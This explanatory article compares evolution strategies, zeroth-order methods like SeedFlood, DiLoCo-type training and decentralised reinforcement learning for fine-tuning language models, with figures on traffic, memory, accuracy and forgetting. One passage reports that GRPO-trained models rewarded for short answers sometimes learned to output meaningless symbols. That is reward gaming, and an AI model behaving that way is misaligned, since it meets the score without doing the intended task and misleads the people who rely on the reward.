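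In the main experiment, Kim and colleagues connected 16 clients in a ring and gave them 1,024 training examples per task to share. They compared SeedFlood with first-order gossip training, in which clients used backpropagation and exchanged updates for all parameters every five iterations. With OPT-1.3B, the first-order method sent 526 GB over each link, which would take nearly 12 hours at 100 Mbit/s. SeedFlood sent 400 KB over the whole run, or 80 bytes per iteration, which would take about 0.03 seconds at the same speed.

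With OPT-1.3B, SeedFlood scored on average 4% lower than the full exchange across six tasks, but the results varied widely. It scored slightly higher on yes-or-no questions, at 67.2% against 66.1%, but much lower at judging whether one text implies another, at 63.2% against 71.8%. With Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model from Alibaba, it scored on average 1.1% lower, but that average covers only two reading tasks. The two methods' scores were close on both.

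Full exchange is the most accurate rival but sends the most data. Kim and colleagues also tested gossip training with a version of LoRA that trains only half of the added parameters. With OPT-1.3B, it sent 315 MB per link and came within 1.5% of full exchange across all eight tasks, while SeedFlood was 3.4% behind. Adding heavy compression cut the traffic to 9.4 MB but left the scores 6% behind. At this network size, SeedFlood therefore beat only other zeroth-order methods and methods that had cut their traffic to a comparable extent.

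### What happens as more clients join

The more ambitious claim is that SeedFlood keeps its accuracy in larger networks. Kim and colleagues tested smaller models, with 125 million and 600 million parameters, and increased the ring from 16 clients to 128 while dividing the same training data among them. Gossip training got worse as the ring grew, because information took longer to travel round it and the clients' models drifted apart. On film-review sentiment, gossip with LoRA fell from 86.1% with 16 clients to 55.2% with 128, not far above guessing. The version that trains half of LoRA's parameters fell only from 86.6% to 84.4%. SeedFlood's scores stayed level or rose, and in the larger networks it overtook the best gossip method.

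With 16 clients, SeedFlood needed 3 to 5 times as many iterations as the LoRA-based first-order methods to reach the same loss. SeedFlood needed fewer iterations as the network grew, because each additional client adds a perturbation to every update and makes the estimated gradient less noisy. The first-order methods needed more as it grew, and some never reached the target loss within 10,000 iterations. Kim and colleagues argue that zeroth-order training and large networks complement each other, because zeroth-order training lets many clients reach agreement with little communication, and a large network supplies the many perturbations that zeroth-order training needs.

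Two features of the comparison favour SeedFlood. The target was the best loss SeedFlood had reached with 16 clients, so the comparison tested speed only up to a level SeedFlood was known to reach. The clients were also connected in a ring, which is especially bad for gossip because distant clients are so many hops apart. When Kim and colleagues arranged 16 clients in a grid, the full-exchange method improved and SeedFlood's average deficit grew from 3.4% to 5.2%. The crossover is therefore good evidence for SeedFlood on large, sparsely connected networks, but it doesn't show that SeedFlood would beat first-order training among clients that can all reach one another or a common server.

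The test closest to developers' usual practice fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8.2-billion-parameter model, on about 27,000 instruction-following examples. Each method ran for 159 iterations on a ring of 32 clients. SeedFlood raised the share of prompts on which the model obeyed every instruction from 46.4% to 51.8%. Gossip training of a small LoRA-type adapter, a first-order method, reached 51.1%, a difference within the variation between runs. Each client sent 183 MB under the first-order method but only 0.04 MB under SeedFlood, about the size of 5,088 eight-byte messages. The score on a broad knowledge test did not fall.

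This is the strongest result for the method, because SeedFlood matched first-order training without extra iterations on a model large enough to be useful. It is also the result most open to doubt. The first-order methods trained only a small adapter, and fine-tuning improved the score by only about five points, so even a sizeable difference in how well the methods learn might not have shown up.

### Model sizes, tasks and simulated networks

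The largest model in these experiments has 13 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 3 billion. Most of the tasks ask the model to choose between a few labels or find a short answer in a passage, and every example comes with the correct answer. Companies also use rewards to fine-tune models that write code and work through long problems. Qiu and colleagues' experiments come closer to this, but their software still sends out full parameters.

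Kim and colleagues simulated their networks by placing many clients' models on two Nvidia A100 chips, or four smaller A6000s, in one server. Qiu's group also ran its experiments on a single cluster. In both cases, the accuracy should carry over to separate sites, but the running times may not. INTELLECT-1 was trained across continents, but with first-order methods.

Over real distances, delay would matter more than bandwidth. If each hop takes 50 milliseconds, which is plausible for machines in different regions, a message needs 0.4 seconds to reach every client in a ring of 16. Over the 5,000 iterations of the main experiment, that adds up to about 33 minutes, still far less than the 12 hours of transmission for full exchange. In a ring of 128, the farthest client is 64 hops away, so the same number of iterations would add almost four and a half hours of waiting.

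Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tested a partial remedy, in which messages travel only a few hops per update and go the rest of the way during later updates. In a ring of 32 clients, four hops per update worked as well as the full 16, at least for a 125-million-parameter model on two tasks. A real network could also avoid most of the delay by having more links than a ring, since machines on the internet can usually reach each other directly or through a server.

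## The case that bandwidth was not the main obstacle

Sending less data speeds up training only if the machines were spending much of their time waiting for data. SeedFlood sent 400 KB over each link where full exchange sent 526 GB, but developers who train over the internet don't use full exchange. They keep backpropagation and cut the traffic until the wait is short. If their methods already work over ordinary internet connections, an ES would save little time by cutting traffic further, and it would still have to make up for the extra trials it needs.

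### Training alone, then exchanging the difference

The best known of these methods is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. A round of DiLoCo-type training has four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy by backpropagation, on its own data, for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others.
3. It subtracts its new parameters from θ, compresses the difference and sends it out.
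4. Every site averages the differences, multiplies the average by a learning rate α and subtracts the result from θ. This outer update gives all the sites the same new parameters.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and local training lowers it to 0.90 at one site and 0.96 at another. The differences, 0.10 and 0.04, average 0.07, so with α = 1 the new value is 0.93. Many versions add momentum, which carries some of the movement from earlier rounds into the next one.

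In Kryś and colleagues' example of training over the internet, synchronising every 500 steps instead of every step raises the share of time spent computing from 6.25% to over 97%.

The drawback is that the copies drift apart while they train alone. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the averaged difference then becomes a poorer match for the update that closely synchronised training would have made. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) gives figures for eight workers on 100 Mbit/s lines. With 100 local steps per round, the chips computed for 36% of the time and the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 18.65. With 1,000 steps, they computed for 85% of the time, but the perplexity was 28.17. By Epoch AI's reading of published results, going from one site to eight also hurts training as much as losing a third of the computing power would.

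### Covenant-72B

Compression lets the sites exchange more often, so their copies of the model have less time to drift apart. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training a model with 72 billion parameters this way over the internet, with participants who could join without approval. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and on average about 17 participants contributed to each round.

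A peer trained for 30 steps and divided the resulting change in its parameters into blocks of 4,096 values. It sent only the 64 largest values in each block, using 2 bits for each rounded value and 12 bits for its position. This shrank a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. The peer stored whatever it had left out and added most of it to the next round's change, so small changes to a parameter could build up until they were large enough to send. Because the peers also exchanged only once every 30 steps, each sent about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent a full gradient at every step.

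Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, the figure was 82.1%.

Lidin and colleagues give line speeds of at most 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up for each node, which are hard to reconcile with the reported 70 seconds. A compressed update is about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mbit/s. Downloading the updates of 19 other peers at 500 Mbit/s takes another ten minutes. The 70 seconds would roughly fit if the limits applied to each of a peer's eight chips, giving the peer a 4 Gbit/s download line. If they applied to the whole peer, the chips would have been computing only about 62% of the time.

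These figures limit what an ES could have gained. With 70 seconds of communication per round, an ES that needed 6% more computation for the same result would have been slower. With 12 minutes per round, it could have used up to about 1.6 times as much computation without being slower.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense completion, scoring 80.6% to LLaMA-2's 84.3%. Training over the internet can therefore produce a sound model of this size, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the finished model is well behind the leading models of 2026.

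The messages could perhaps be compressed further, but the resulting errors need care. Reddy (2026) simulated DiLoCo-type training over long-distance fibre in *A Link Budget for Learning*. A tiny network trained to convergence needed about 5 bits per value, while one bit was enough for a 70-million-parameter language model in early training. When Reddy sent the tiny network's updates at 4 bits per value, the increase in its loss grew from 1.8% after 40 rounds to 86% after 640, because the sites' copies of the network gradually drifted from the hub's copy. The increase disappeared once the hub applied the same rounded update to its own copy that it sent to the sites.

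Slow or broken machines are also becoming less of a problem. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that groups of machines can train without waiting for each other, even when hardware keeps failing, and still produce models that do as well on later tests as those from standard data-parallel training.

### Sending text one way and weights the other

Reinforcement learning is a closer alternative to ES for fine-tuning, since both use scored attempts to improve a model. To decentralise it, developers divide the work between inference workers and a trainer. The inference workers each hold a copy of the current model, generate answers to problems and score them. They send the text and rewards to the trainer, which computes the gradient by backpropagation, updates the model and sends back the new weights.

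*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of this kind, in which Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming problems. Volunteers' machines wrote the answers, and a cluster that the company trusted computed the gradients. Each round used 4,096 answers. If every answer were 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments) long, at 4 bytes per token, the workers together would send about 160 MB per round. But each worker had to download 62 GB of weights, which took 14 minutes on average.

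The workers kept writing answers during the download, using slightly outdated weights. In an earlier test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using weights up to four steps old had not slowed learning. The scattered inference workers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trainer.

The model improved only slightly. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8, but its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues note that the starting model had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for gains. The run is therefore better evidence about networking than about how much such training can improve a model.

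An ES would avoid the 62 GB download, which would take 83 minutes on a 100 Mbit/s line. However, Miahi and Belilovsky found a way to shrink such downloads more than 100-fold and still give the workers exactly the same weights (*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, 2026).

The PULSE method takes advantage of rounding. The trainer stores each weight at high precision, but the workers use a version rounded to 2 bytes. Between 0.5 and 1, the rounded values are about 0.004 apart, while a typical reinforcement learning step moves a weight by about 0.000003. A weight in that range usually needs hundreds of steps in the same direction before its rounded value changes. About 99% of the rounded weights therefore stay the same from one step to the next, so the trainer can send only the positions and new values of those that change.

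Miahi and Belilovsky used this to train 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics and programming over the public internet. The average download was 108 MB instead of 14 GB, which takes 9 seconds instead of 19 minutes at 100 Mbit/s. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, with updates made 60 to 101 times smaller. For the largest model, an update made 100 times smaller would still be about 13 GB and take 18 minutes to download at 100 Mbit/s. That is tolerable if the workers can keep generating answers during the download.

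The trainer can also be split across locations. Miahi and Belilovsky combined PULSE with DiLoCo-type training. Four trainers each took several local steps, then exchanged only the changes large enough to affect the rounded weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut each trainer's message from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB, and the final math scores matched those of ordinary DiLoCo.

An ES would still send far less data, but a home internet connection can deliver 108 MB in seconds. If generating the answers takes 20 minutes, a 9-second download adds less than 1% to the time. The remaining advantage of an ES is that no machine has to compute gradients, so the participants wouldn't need a trainer.

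Another project, Gensyn's *RL Swarm*, avoids exchanging weights by having each participant train a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model. Participants send each other answers, critiques and votes as short texts, and a laptop is enough to take part. However, this produces many small models instead of a single shared one.

### Every worker has to run the whole model

In an ES, each reward measures how well the complete model performed, so every worker needs a full copy. At 2 bytes per parameter, a copy takes 144 GB for a model with 72 billion parameters and 1.3 TB for one with 671 billion. Running the model requires additional working memory.

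DiLoCo-type training has the same requirement, which *FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls the "full-replica" barrier, and also needs extra memory for backpropagation. Inference workers in reinforcement learning, like ES workers, only need to run the model. Kryś and colleagues note that an Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 GB of memory can run the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, although the model fits only if each parameter takes up less than a byte.

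Machines too small to hold the whole model could split one copy between them, but they would then have to exchange large amounts of data again. Suppose two households split Covenant-72B, with half the layers in each. For every token, the first household would have to send the second its last layer's output, a list of intermediate values called activations. The list has 8,192 values of 2 bytes each, or 16 KB per token. Scoring one perturbation on 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would send 16 GB over the link. With a population of 30, each update would send almost 500 GB, which would take about 11 hours at 100 Mbit/s. The rewards would still be tiny messages, but the households would need a link as fast as a data centre's to calculate them.

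Delay adds to the problem, because a model must generate each token before starting the next. BigScience's *Petals*, a volunteer network that splits models between participants, generates up to 6 tokens per second in a single conversation with a 70-billion-parameter model. That is fast enough for chatting, but a 1,000-token answer takes almost three minutes. The machines can work on many answers at once, but this increases traffic as well as total output.

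Splitting a model over the internet may be feasible. Epoch AI explains that doubling the width of the layers doubles the activations but quadruples the computation, so larger models spend a smaller share of their time communicating. It also reports that the start-up Pluralis Research compressed activations up to 100-fold and trained an 8-billion-parameter model across scattered machines. With that compression, the two households would exchange 5 GB per update, which would take about seven minutes at 100 Mbit/s. This might be practical, but the machines would no longer be exchanging only seeds and scalars, and first-order methods can use the same compression.

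Sani and colleagues avoided sending activations between sites in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many parts, or experts, for each token. Each site holds some of the experts and skips the ones it lacks. This cut communication by a factor of up to 1.42 compared with other low-communication methods, but for models with about 100 billion parameters they calculated the savings rather than measuring them. If an ES used this method, the sites would score different partial models, and the update rule would have to account for that.

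The memory requirement weakens the idea that tiny messages would open up training to everyone. Households can run small models, but they can already receive reinforcement learning updates for models of that size in seconds. The largest models mostly need servers with several specialised chips, and the owners of such servers can usually get a fast connection. An evolution strategy would help most between these extremes, such as on a desktop computer with a large memory and a slow connection.

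### Computing power and the needs of fine-tuning

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that computing power was scarcer than bandwidth. The largest decentralised runs at that time used about 1,000 times less computation than the leading models. They had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, while frontier training was growing 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

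Epoch AI doubts that the networks can attract enough hardware to keep growing at this rate, and smaller messages would not solve that problem. It compares them with Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, and with Bitcoin. At its peak, Folding@home could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to buy an AI data centre large enough for a frontier training run at the time. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised networks could grow another 30- to 3,000-fold, but considers them unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade. The range is wide because nobody knows whether AI training will attract volunteers on the scale of Folding@home or investors on the scale of Bitcoin.

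Fine-tuning needs far less computation than pre-training. Lidin and colleagues pre-trained Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it for conversation on 14.8 billion, or 1.3% as many. During pre-training, each peer processed about 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes. At that rate, a single peer with eight chips could have done the fine-tuning in about 17 days.

This reply answers Epoch AI's objection but removes much of the reason to scatter the work. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned their model separately from the internet network used to pre-train it. Reinforcement learning can need much more computation, because the model may write many tokens for every update. Yet Epoch AI notes that even for this, Prime Intellect used a centralised setting for INTELLECT-3, its larger successor to INTELLECT-2. Scattered fine-tuning makes most sense for people who can't pool their data, don't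 have access to a suitable cluster, or don't want to be seen using one.

The table compares the four approaches. The traffic figures are for a model with 8 billion parameters, assuming Covenant-72B's compression for DiLoCo-type training, PULSE's 130-fold reduction for reinforcement learning, and 30 trials per update for the ES.

| Method | Traffic | Memory per worker | Backpropagation | Largest model shown |
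|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient exchange | Each worker sends 16 GB every step | Model, gradients and other training data | On every worker | Hundreds of billions of parameters, inside data centres |
| DiLoCo-type training | Each worker sends about 220 MB every 30 steps | Model, gradients and other training data | On every worker | 72 billion (Covenant-72B) |
| Decentralised reinforcement learning | Each inference worker receives about 120 MB per update and sends text | Model only for inference workers; gradients and other training data as well for the trainer | On the trainer only | 32 billion (INTELLECT-2, which sent full weights) |
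| Seed-and-scalar ES | All workers together report 240 bytes per update | Model only | None | 13 billion (FeedSign, a related zeroth-order method) |

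## How many evaluations an update needs

Spreading an ES over many machines is worthwhile only if the model learns enough from each trial. Researchers long assumed it couldn't, because random search seems to get harder the more parameters a model has.

### The number of parameters and the number that matter

The worry is easiest to see when the reward changes in proportion to the parameters. Let G be the true gradient and g the estimate from N perturbations, each tried in both directions. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, give the expected squared error for d parameters:

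average of |g − G|² = (d + 1)/N × |G|²

With 8 billion parameters and 30 perturbations, the squared error is about 270 million times the squared length of the gradient. The error is therefore about 16,000 times as long as the gradient, and almost all of each update is noise. Qiu and colleagues also cite a 2019 theoretical analysis by Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, in which the difficulty of searching over parameters grows with the square of their number.

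The reply, as in Li and colleagues' proof, is that noise does harm only in directions where it changes the loss. Suppose the loss curves equally in k directions, which include the direction of the gradient, and is flat in all the others. Within those k directions, the average squared length of the estimate is

(1 + (k + 1)/N) × |G|²

while the exact gradient has a squared length of |G|². To avoid overshooting, the ES has to shrink its steps by the factor in brackets, so it needs that many times as many steps as first-order training. If k were 8 billion, an ES with 30 perturbations would need about 270 million times as many. If k were 300, it would need 11 times as many, whatever the size of the model.

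Real models are less tidy than this, but fine-tuning seems to depend on relatively few directions, as FedKSeed's small pool of seeds suggested. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took models that an ES had trained on mathematics and reset the changed parameters, starting with those that had changed least. Accuracy stayed broadly stable until they had reset most of them. The largest changes were mainly in the layers that rescale the model's intermediate values and those that route information between tokens. This is suggestive, but they could identify the important changes only after training, so the experiment doesn't measure how many directions the ES had to search.

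The number of parameters, d, also limits the noise scale, σ. A perturbation has a length of about σ√d, which is 89 for 8 billion parameters and a σ of 0.001. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the ES update approaches the true gradient as models grow if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. With a larger σ, the trials land too far from the current model to measure the slope of the reward around it. In Kaya and Hashemi's tests on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70% to 100%.

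### Results against reinforcement learning

Qiu's group compared ES with two kinds of reinforcement learning, GRPO and PPO. In GRPO, a common method for training models to reason, the model writes several answers to each problem, and backpropagation makes the better-than-average ones more likely. PPO, an older method, compares each answer's reward with a second network's prediction. The table shows accuracy on Countdown for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. It includes two implementations of GRPO and a variant called Dr. GRPO.

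| Parameters | Before training | PPO | GRPO, first version | GRPO, second version | Dr. GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.0% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.2% | 13.9% | 27.8% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 30.9% | 37.8% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 66.8% |

ES scored highest at every model size with a population of 30 and the same settings throughout, although Qiu's group tuned the reinforcement learning runs separately for each model. But its lead depends heavily on the reinforcement learning software. For the smallest model, switching between two implementations of GRPO raised GRPO's score from 0.3% to 13.0%, which removed nearly all of the gap.

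*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the same ES code but reports the opposite order, with GRPO scoring higher in seven of eight comparisons across two small models and four tasks. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 53.0% with ES and 56.4% with GRPO, both far above the scores in the table. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached 15.2% with ES and 37.6% with GRPO. Apart from that Llama result, ES was never more than about four points behind. Abdi's group suggest that differences in GRPO implementations, settings or evaluation may explain why their results differ from the earlier ones. The safest reading is that ES can roughly match reinforcement learning on such tasks, but that its large lead on Countdown has not held up.

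The 2026 revision of Qiu's paper covers more tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ES improved on five mathematics benchmarks and did about as well as three published models trained with reinforcement learning. ES also raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles, and a 3-billion-parameter model from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku. When the group rewarded a model for short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce strings of meaningless symbols unless the group added a penalty for straying from the original model. Models trained with ES did not do this, and their rewards varied much less from run to run.

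### Computing time

Two methods can reach similar accuracy with very different amounts of computation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems using a search tool and a Python interpreter. GRPO raised its validation accuracy from 49.2% to 91.5% in 16 updates, which took an estimated 79 GPU-hours. ES reached 91.7%, but took 112 updates and 481 GPU-hours. Each ES update took slightly less GPU time than a GRPO update, so the sixfold difference came entirely from the number of updates.

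In the same experiments, ES needed more computation than GRPO but less memory. With conversations of up to 128,000 tokens, ES ran on a single chip with 24 GB of memory. Of the configurations that Wang's group tried, GRPO ran only on the largest, which had eight chips with 48 GB each. Someone with one desktop graphics card can therefore use ES where GRPO wouldn't run, but 481 GPU-hours of work would take about three weeks, assuming a card as fast as theirs. Dividing the trials among many such cards would shorten the wait.

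The sixfold figure probably overstates the gap. Wang's group also developed a method called CoPES, which randomly divides the parameters into four groups for each update and perturbs one group at a time. After 16 updates, CoPES had achieved 92% of GRPO's improvement, against 67% for standard ES. But doubling the learning rate of standard ES had much of the same effect. On the test problems from the MATH dataset, accuracy after 16 updates was 80.4% with standard ES, 88.2% with the doubled rate and 90.2% with CoPES. The original learning rate therefore seems to have been lower than it needed to be.

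Ba's group gave ES and GRPO the same amount of computation, using 32 perturbations for ES and 8 answers per problem for GRPO. On four sets of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 47.7% on a single attempt before training, 49.9% after ES and 52.9% after GRPO. When the model had 32 attempts at each problem and needed only one correct answer, ES was slightly better, at 78.9% against 78.0%. GRPO tends to concentrate the model on solutions it already favours, while ES preserves more variety. That variety is useful when a program can check many attempts, but for a user who wants one right answer, ES gave less than half the improvement that GRPO did.

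### Making each trial cheaper

Running the trials faster is one way to narrow this gap. An ordinary perturbation gives every trial its own version of each weight matrix. A chip can multiply thousands of inputs by one shared matrix efficiently, but with thousands of different matrices, fetching them from memory takes most of the time. Qiu's group avoided this by running few perturbations at a time, each on many problems.

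Sarkar's group avoided it by changing the perturbations. In their method, EGGROLL, the perturbation of an m × n matrix is the product of two much thinner matrices, of sizes m × r and r × n. At rank r = 1, these are two lists of numbers, a and b, and each entry of the perturbation is an entry of a times an entry of b. If a = (1, 2) and b = (3, −1), the perturbation has the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). To apply it to an input x = (1, 1), the chip multiplies x by b to get 3 − 1 = 2, then multiplies a by 2 to get (2, 4), without building the matrix. The much larger multiplication by the original weights uses the same weights in every trial, so the chip can do it for the whole population together and then add each trial's small correction.

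EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of generating text alone and was about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES with large populations. It also suits seed-and-scalar communication because workers need far less computation to rebuild each other's perturbations. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a worker generates 8,192 random numbers per perturbation instead of 16.8 million. Each perturbation is simple, but the update adds up many of them, so it can change the matrix in any way.

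Using such restricted perturbations might be expected to make the estimate noisier. Kaya and Hashemi calculated the effect in September 2026. For one matrix, the factor d + 1 in the error formula becomes

mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r

At rank one and a width of 4,096, the last term adds only 0.098%. Using a low rank therefore adds little, but it doesn't reduce the much larger term mn, which is the original problem of dimension. Rank-one EGGROLL is also repelled from the best point of one artificial reward function, constructed as a counterexample. In tests on small blocks of a real language model, though, the average update pointed in nearly the same direction as the true gradient at every rank tested.

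Sarkar's group used EGGROLL's best-known population size, 1,048,576, to pre-train a tiny model, not to fine-tune a large one. The model had six layers, used only 8-bit integers and predicted text one character at a time. It reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a Transformer of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. The ES run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. With a population of two, the model did far worse, which fits the idea that a model starting from random parameters has many more directions to learn than one that is already capable.

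For fine-tuning, Sarkar's group mainly used RWKV-7, a recurrent model. With the same hardware and running time, a 1.5-billion-parameter version reached 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. EGGROLL also did better than GRPO with a 7-billion-parameter version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After 12 hours on 32 chips, EGGROLL raised a 14-billion-parameter version's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to 30%, but GRPO needed too much memory to run for comparison. Using RWKV-7 gives EGGROLL an advantage because the model needs the same small amount of memory however long the text is, which leaves room for more trials. On Qwen models, which are Transformers like most current language models, EGGROLL and GRPO performed about equally well.

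### How small a population can be

Malladi's group fine-tuned models with one pair of trials per update, whereas Qiu's group used 30 trials. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, attribute much of the difference to the kind of score. A smooth loss almost always differs between the two perturbed models in a pair, so a single pair gives the model something to learn from. Pass-or-fail rewards often tie, and a pair contributes nothing to the update when, for example, both perturbed models solve 7 of 16 problems.

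Cho and Han estimate the probability of a tie as

q ≈ 1/√(4πB p(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

where B is the number of problems, p is the model's accuracy, and ρ measures how far the two perturbed models succeed and fail on the same problems. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 16 GSM8K problems, p was 0.466 and ρ was 0.424, so the formula gives 0.19, which matches the rate they measured. The probability that N pairs all tie is q to the power N. With two pairs, that is less than 4%. In all 12 combinations of model and batch size that they tested, five pairs or fewer were enough to give at least a 95% chance of one untied pair.

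So ties alone don't explain the need for 30 trials. Cho and Han blame the common practice of normalising the scores. Suppose that in one update the two pairs differ by 8 problems and 0 problems, and in another by 1 and 0. Normalisation turns both sets of differences into +1 and −1. A difference of one problem, which could be luck, then moves the model as far as a difference of 8. The model also moves along the tied perturbation, even though the tie gave no evidence for either direction.

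With normalisation, training with two pairs collapsed towards zero accuracy for all three model sizes on both tasks tested. Without it, accuracy improved in five of the six cases and held steady in the sixth, where the smallest model was too weak for the task. Two pairs can therefore work, but these results don't show that they work as well as 30 trials. Ba's group, by contrast, found that normalisation improved training. They used unpaired trials, which need the mean subtracted, and a larger population, which gives a more reliable standard deviation.

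Ba's group also report that larger models need smaller populations. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with populations from 8 to 64. These are the average rewards after 300 updates:

| Parameters | 8 trials | 16 trials | 32 trials | 64 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.442 | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.529 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.828 | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.844 |
| 3 billion | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.903 |

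Increasing the number of trials from 16 to 64 gained 0.035 for the smallest model but only 0.005 and 0.003 for the others. The larger models had less room to improve, but even as a share of the remaining errors, the gains were 7.5%, 3.3% and 3.1%, a clear drop from the first model to the second but almost none from the second to the third. These results are enough to reject the old fear that populations must grow with the model. But they only cover models up to 3 billion parameters, so we can't use them to predict how few trials a model with 70 billion would need.

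### A ceiling on useful workers

Small populations save computation but leave less work to share out. Each answer that a perturbed model generates is an independent job, so the number of jobs in an update is at most the number of trials times the number of problems. Any workers beyond that number would be idle until the next update. Wang's group tried 40 perturbations on 64 problems, which makes 2,560 jobs. Qiu's Countdown runs had 6,000 jobs per update if each of the 30 trials used all 200 training problems. Cho and Han used two pairs of perturbations, or four trials, on 16 problems, which makes only 64 jobs.

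The practical limit is lower, because a chip is efficient only when it generates many answers at once. Sarkar's group generated 1,024 at a time on each chip with a 7-billion-parameter recurrent model. At that density, three chips could handle all of Wang's 2,560 jobs. Transformers need more memory for each answer, so the work would take more chips, but giving every answer its own machine would still waste most of each machine's capacity. Adding workers doesn't reduce the time needed to generate a single answer. If a machine generates 50 tokens per second and the longest answer has 3,000 tokens, each update takes at least a minute, and 500 updates take more than eight hours.

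A developer with more workers could increase the population. Cho and Han show that this initially costs nothing in total computation. With a smooth loss and small steps, 100 updates with 30 pairs each do about as much as 3,000 updates with one pair, provided the learning rate is 30 times higher. The trade stops working once the steps become too large for the curvature of the loss. In the simple model with 300 curved directions, it runs out like this:

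| Perturbations per update | Updates needed for each first-order update | Perturbations tried in total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11 | 331 |
| 300 | 2 | 601 |
| 3,000 | 1.1 | 3,301 |

The first tenfold increase in workers makes training 5.5 times faster and uses 1.8 times as much computation. The second less than doubles the speed and uses 5.5 times as much computation. This also fits the results from SeedFlood, which needed fewer iterations as its network grew.

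Experiments suggest that fine-tuning can reach this point early. In Ba's test, doubling the population from 32 to 64 made little difference to any of the models. Kaya and Hashemi found something similar with LOO-ROLL, their improved version of EGGROLL. EGGROLL tries each perturbation in both directions, whereas LOO-ROLL tries it once and compares its score with the average score of the other perturbations. LOO-ROLL can therefore test twice as many perturbations in the same number of trials, which halved the squared error of the update. But when both methods used the same number of updates and trials, the better estimate made no detectable difference in 13 of 14 comparisons.

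LOO-ROLL did help when Kaya and Hashemi used the saved trials to make more updates in the same time. For a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 79.1% on GSM8K and from 44.7% to 52.8% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. In those runs, the number of updates limited accuracy more than the noise in each update did. This limits the benefit of scattering the work, because updates have to happen one after another and extra machines can only improve the estimate within each. A fine-tuning run like these could keep dozens of machines busy, and perhaps hundreds with long answers and large batches, but most machines in a network of 100,000 volunteers would be idle.

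### Forgetting

A model can also lose old abilities as it learns a new task. Abdi's group trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on the commonsense completion test HellaSwag. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 updates, ES had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far from their starting values as GRPO had. The group proposes that this drift caused the decline.

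Ba's group disagree that drift must cause forgetting. Their ES runs also moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but the models mostly kept their other abilities. After training on GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 77.7% to 81.6% on that task, and its average single-attempt score on five other tasks rose from 37.3% to 38.8%. They argue that most of the drift is a random walk in directions that hardly affect the model's behaviour. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting, since Abdi's group trained on only 200 examples.

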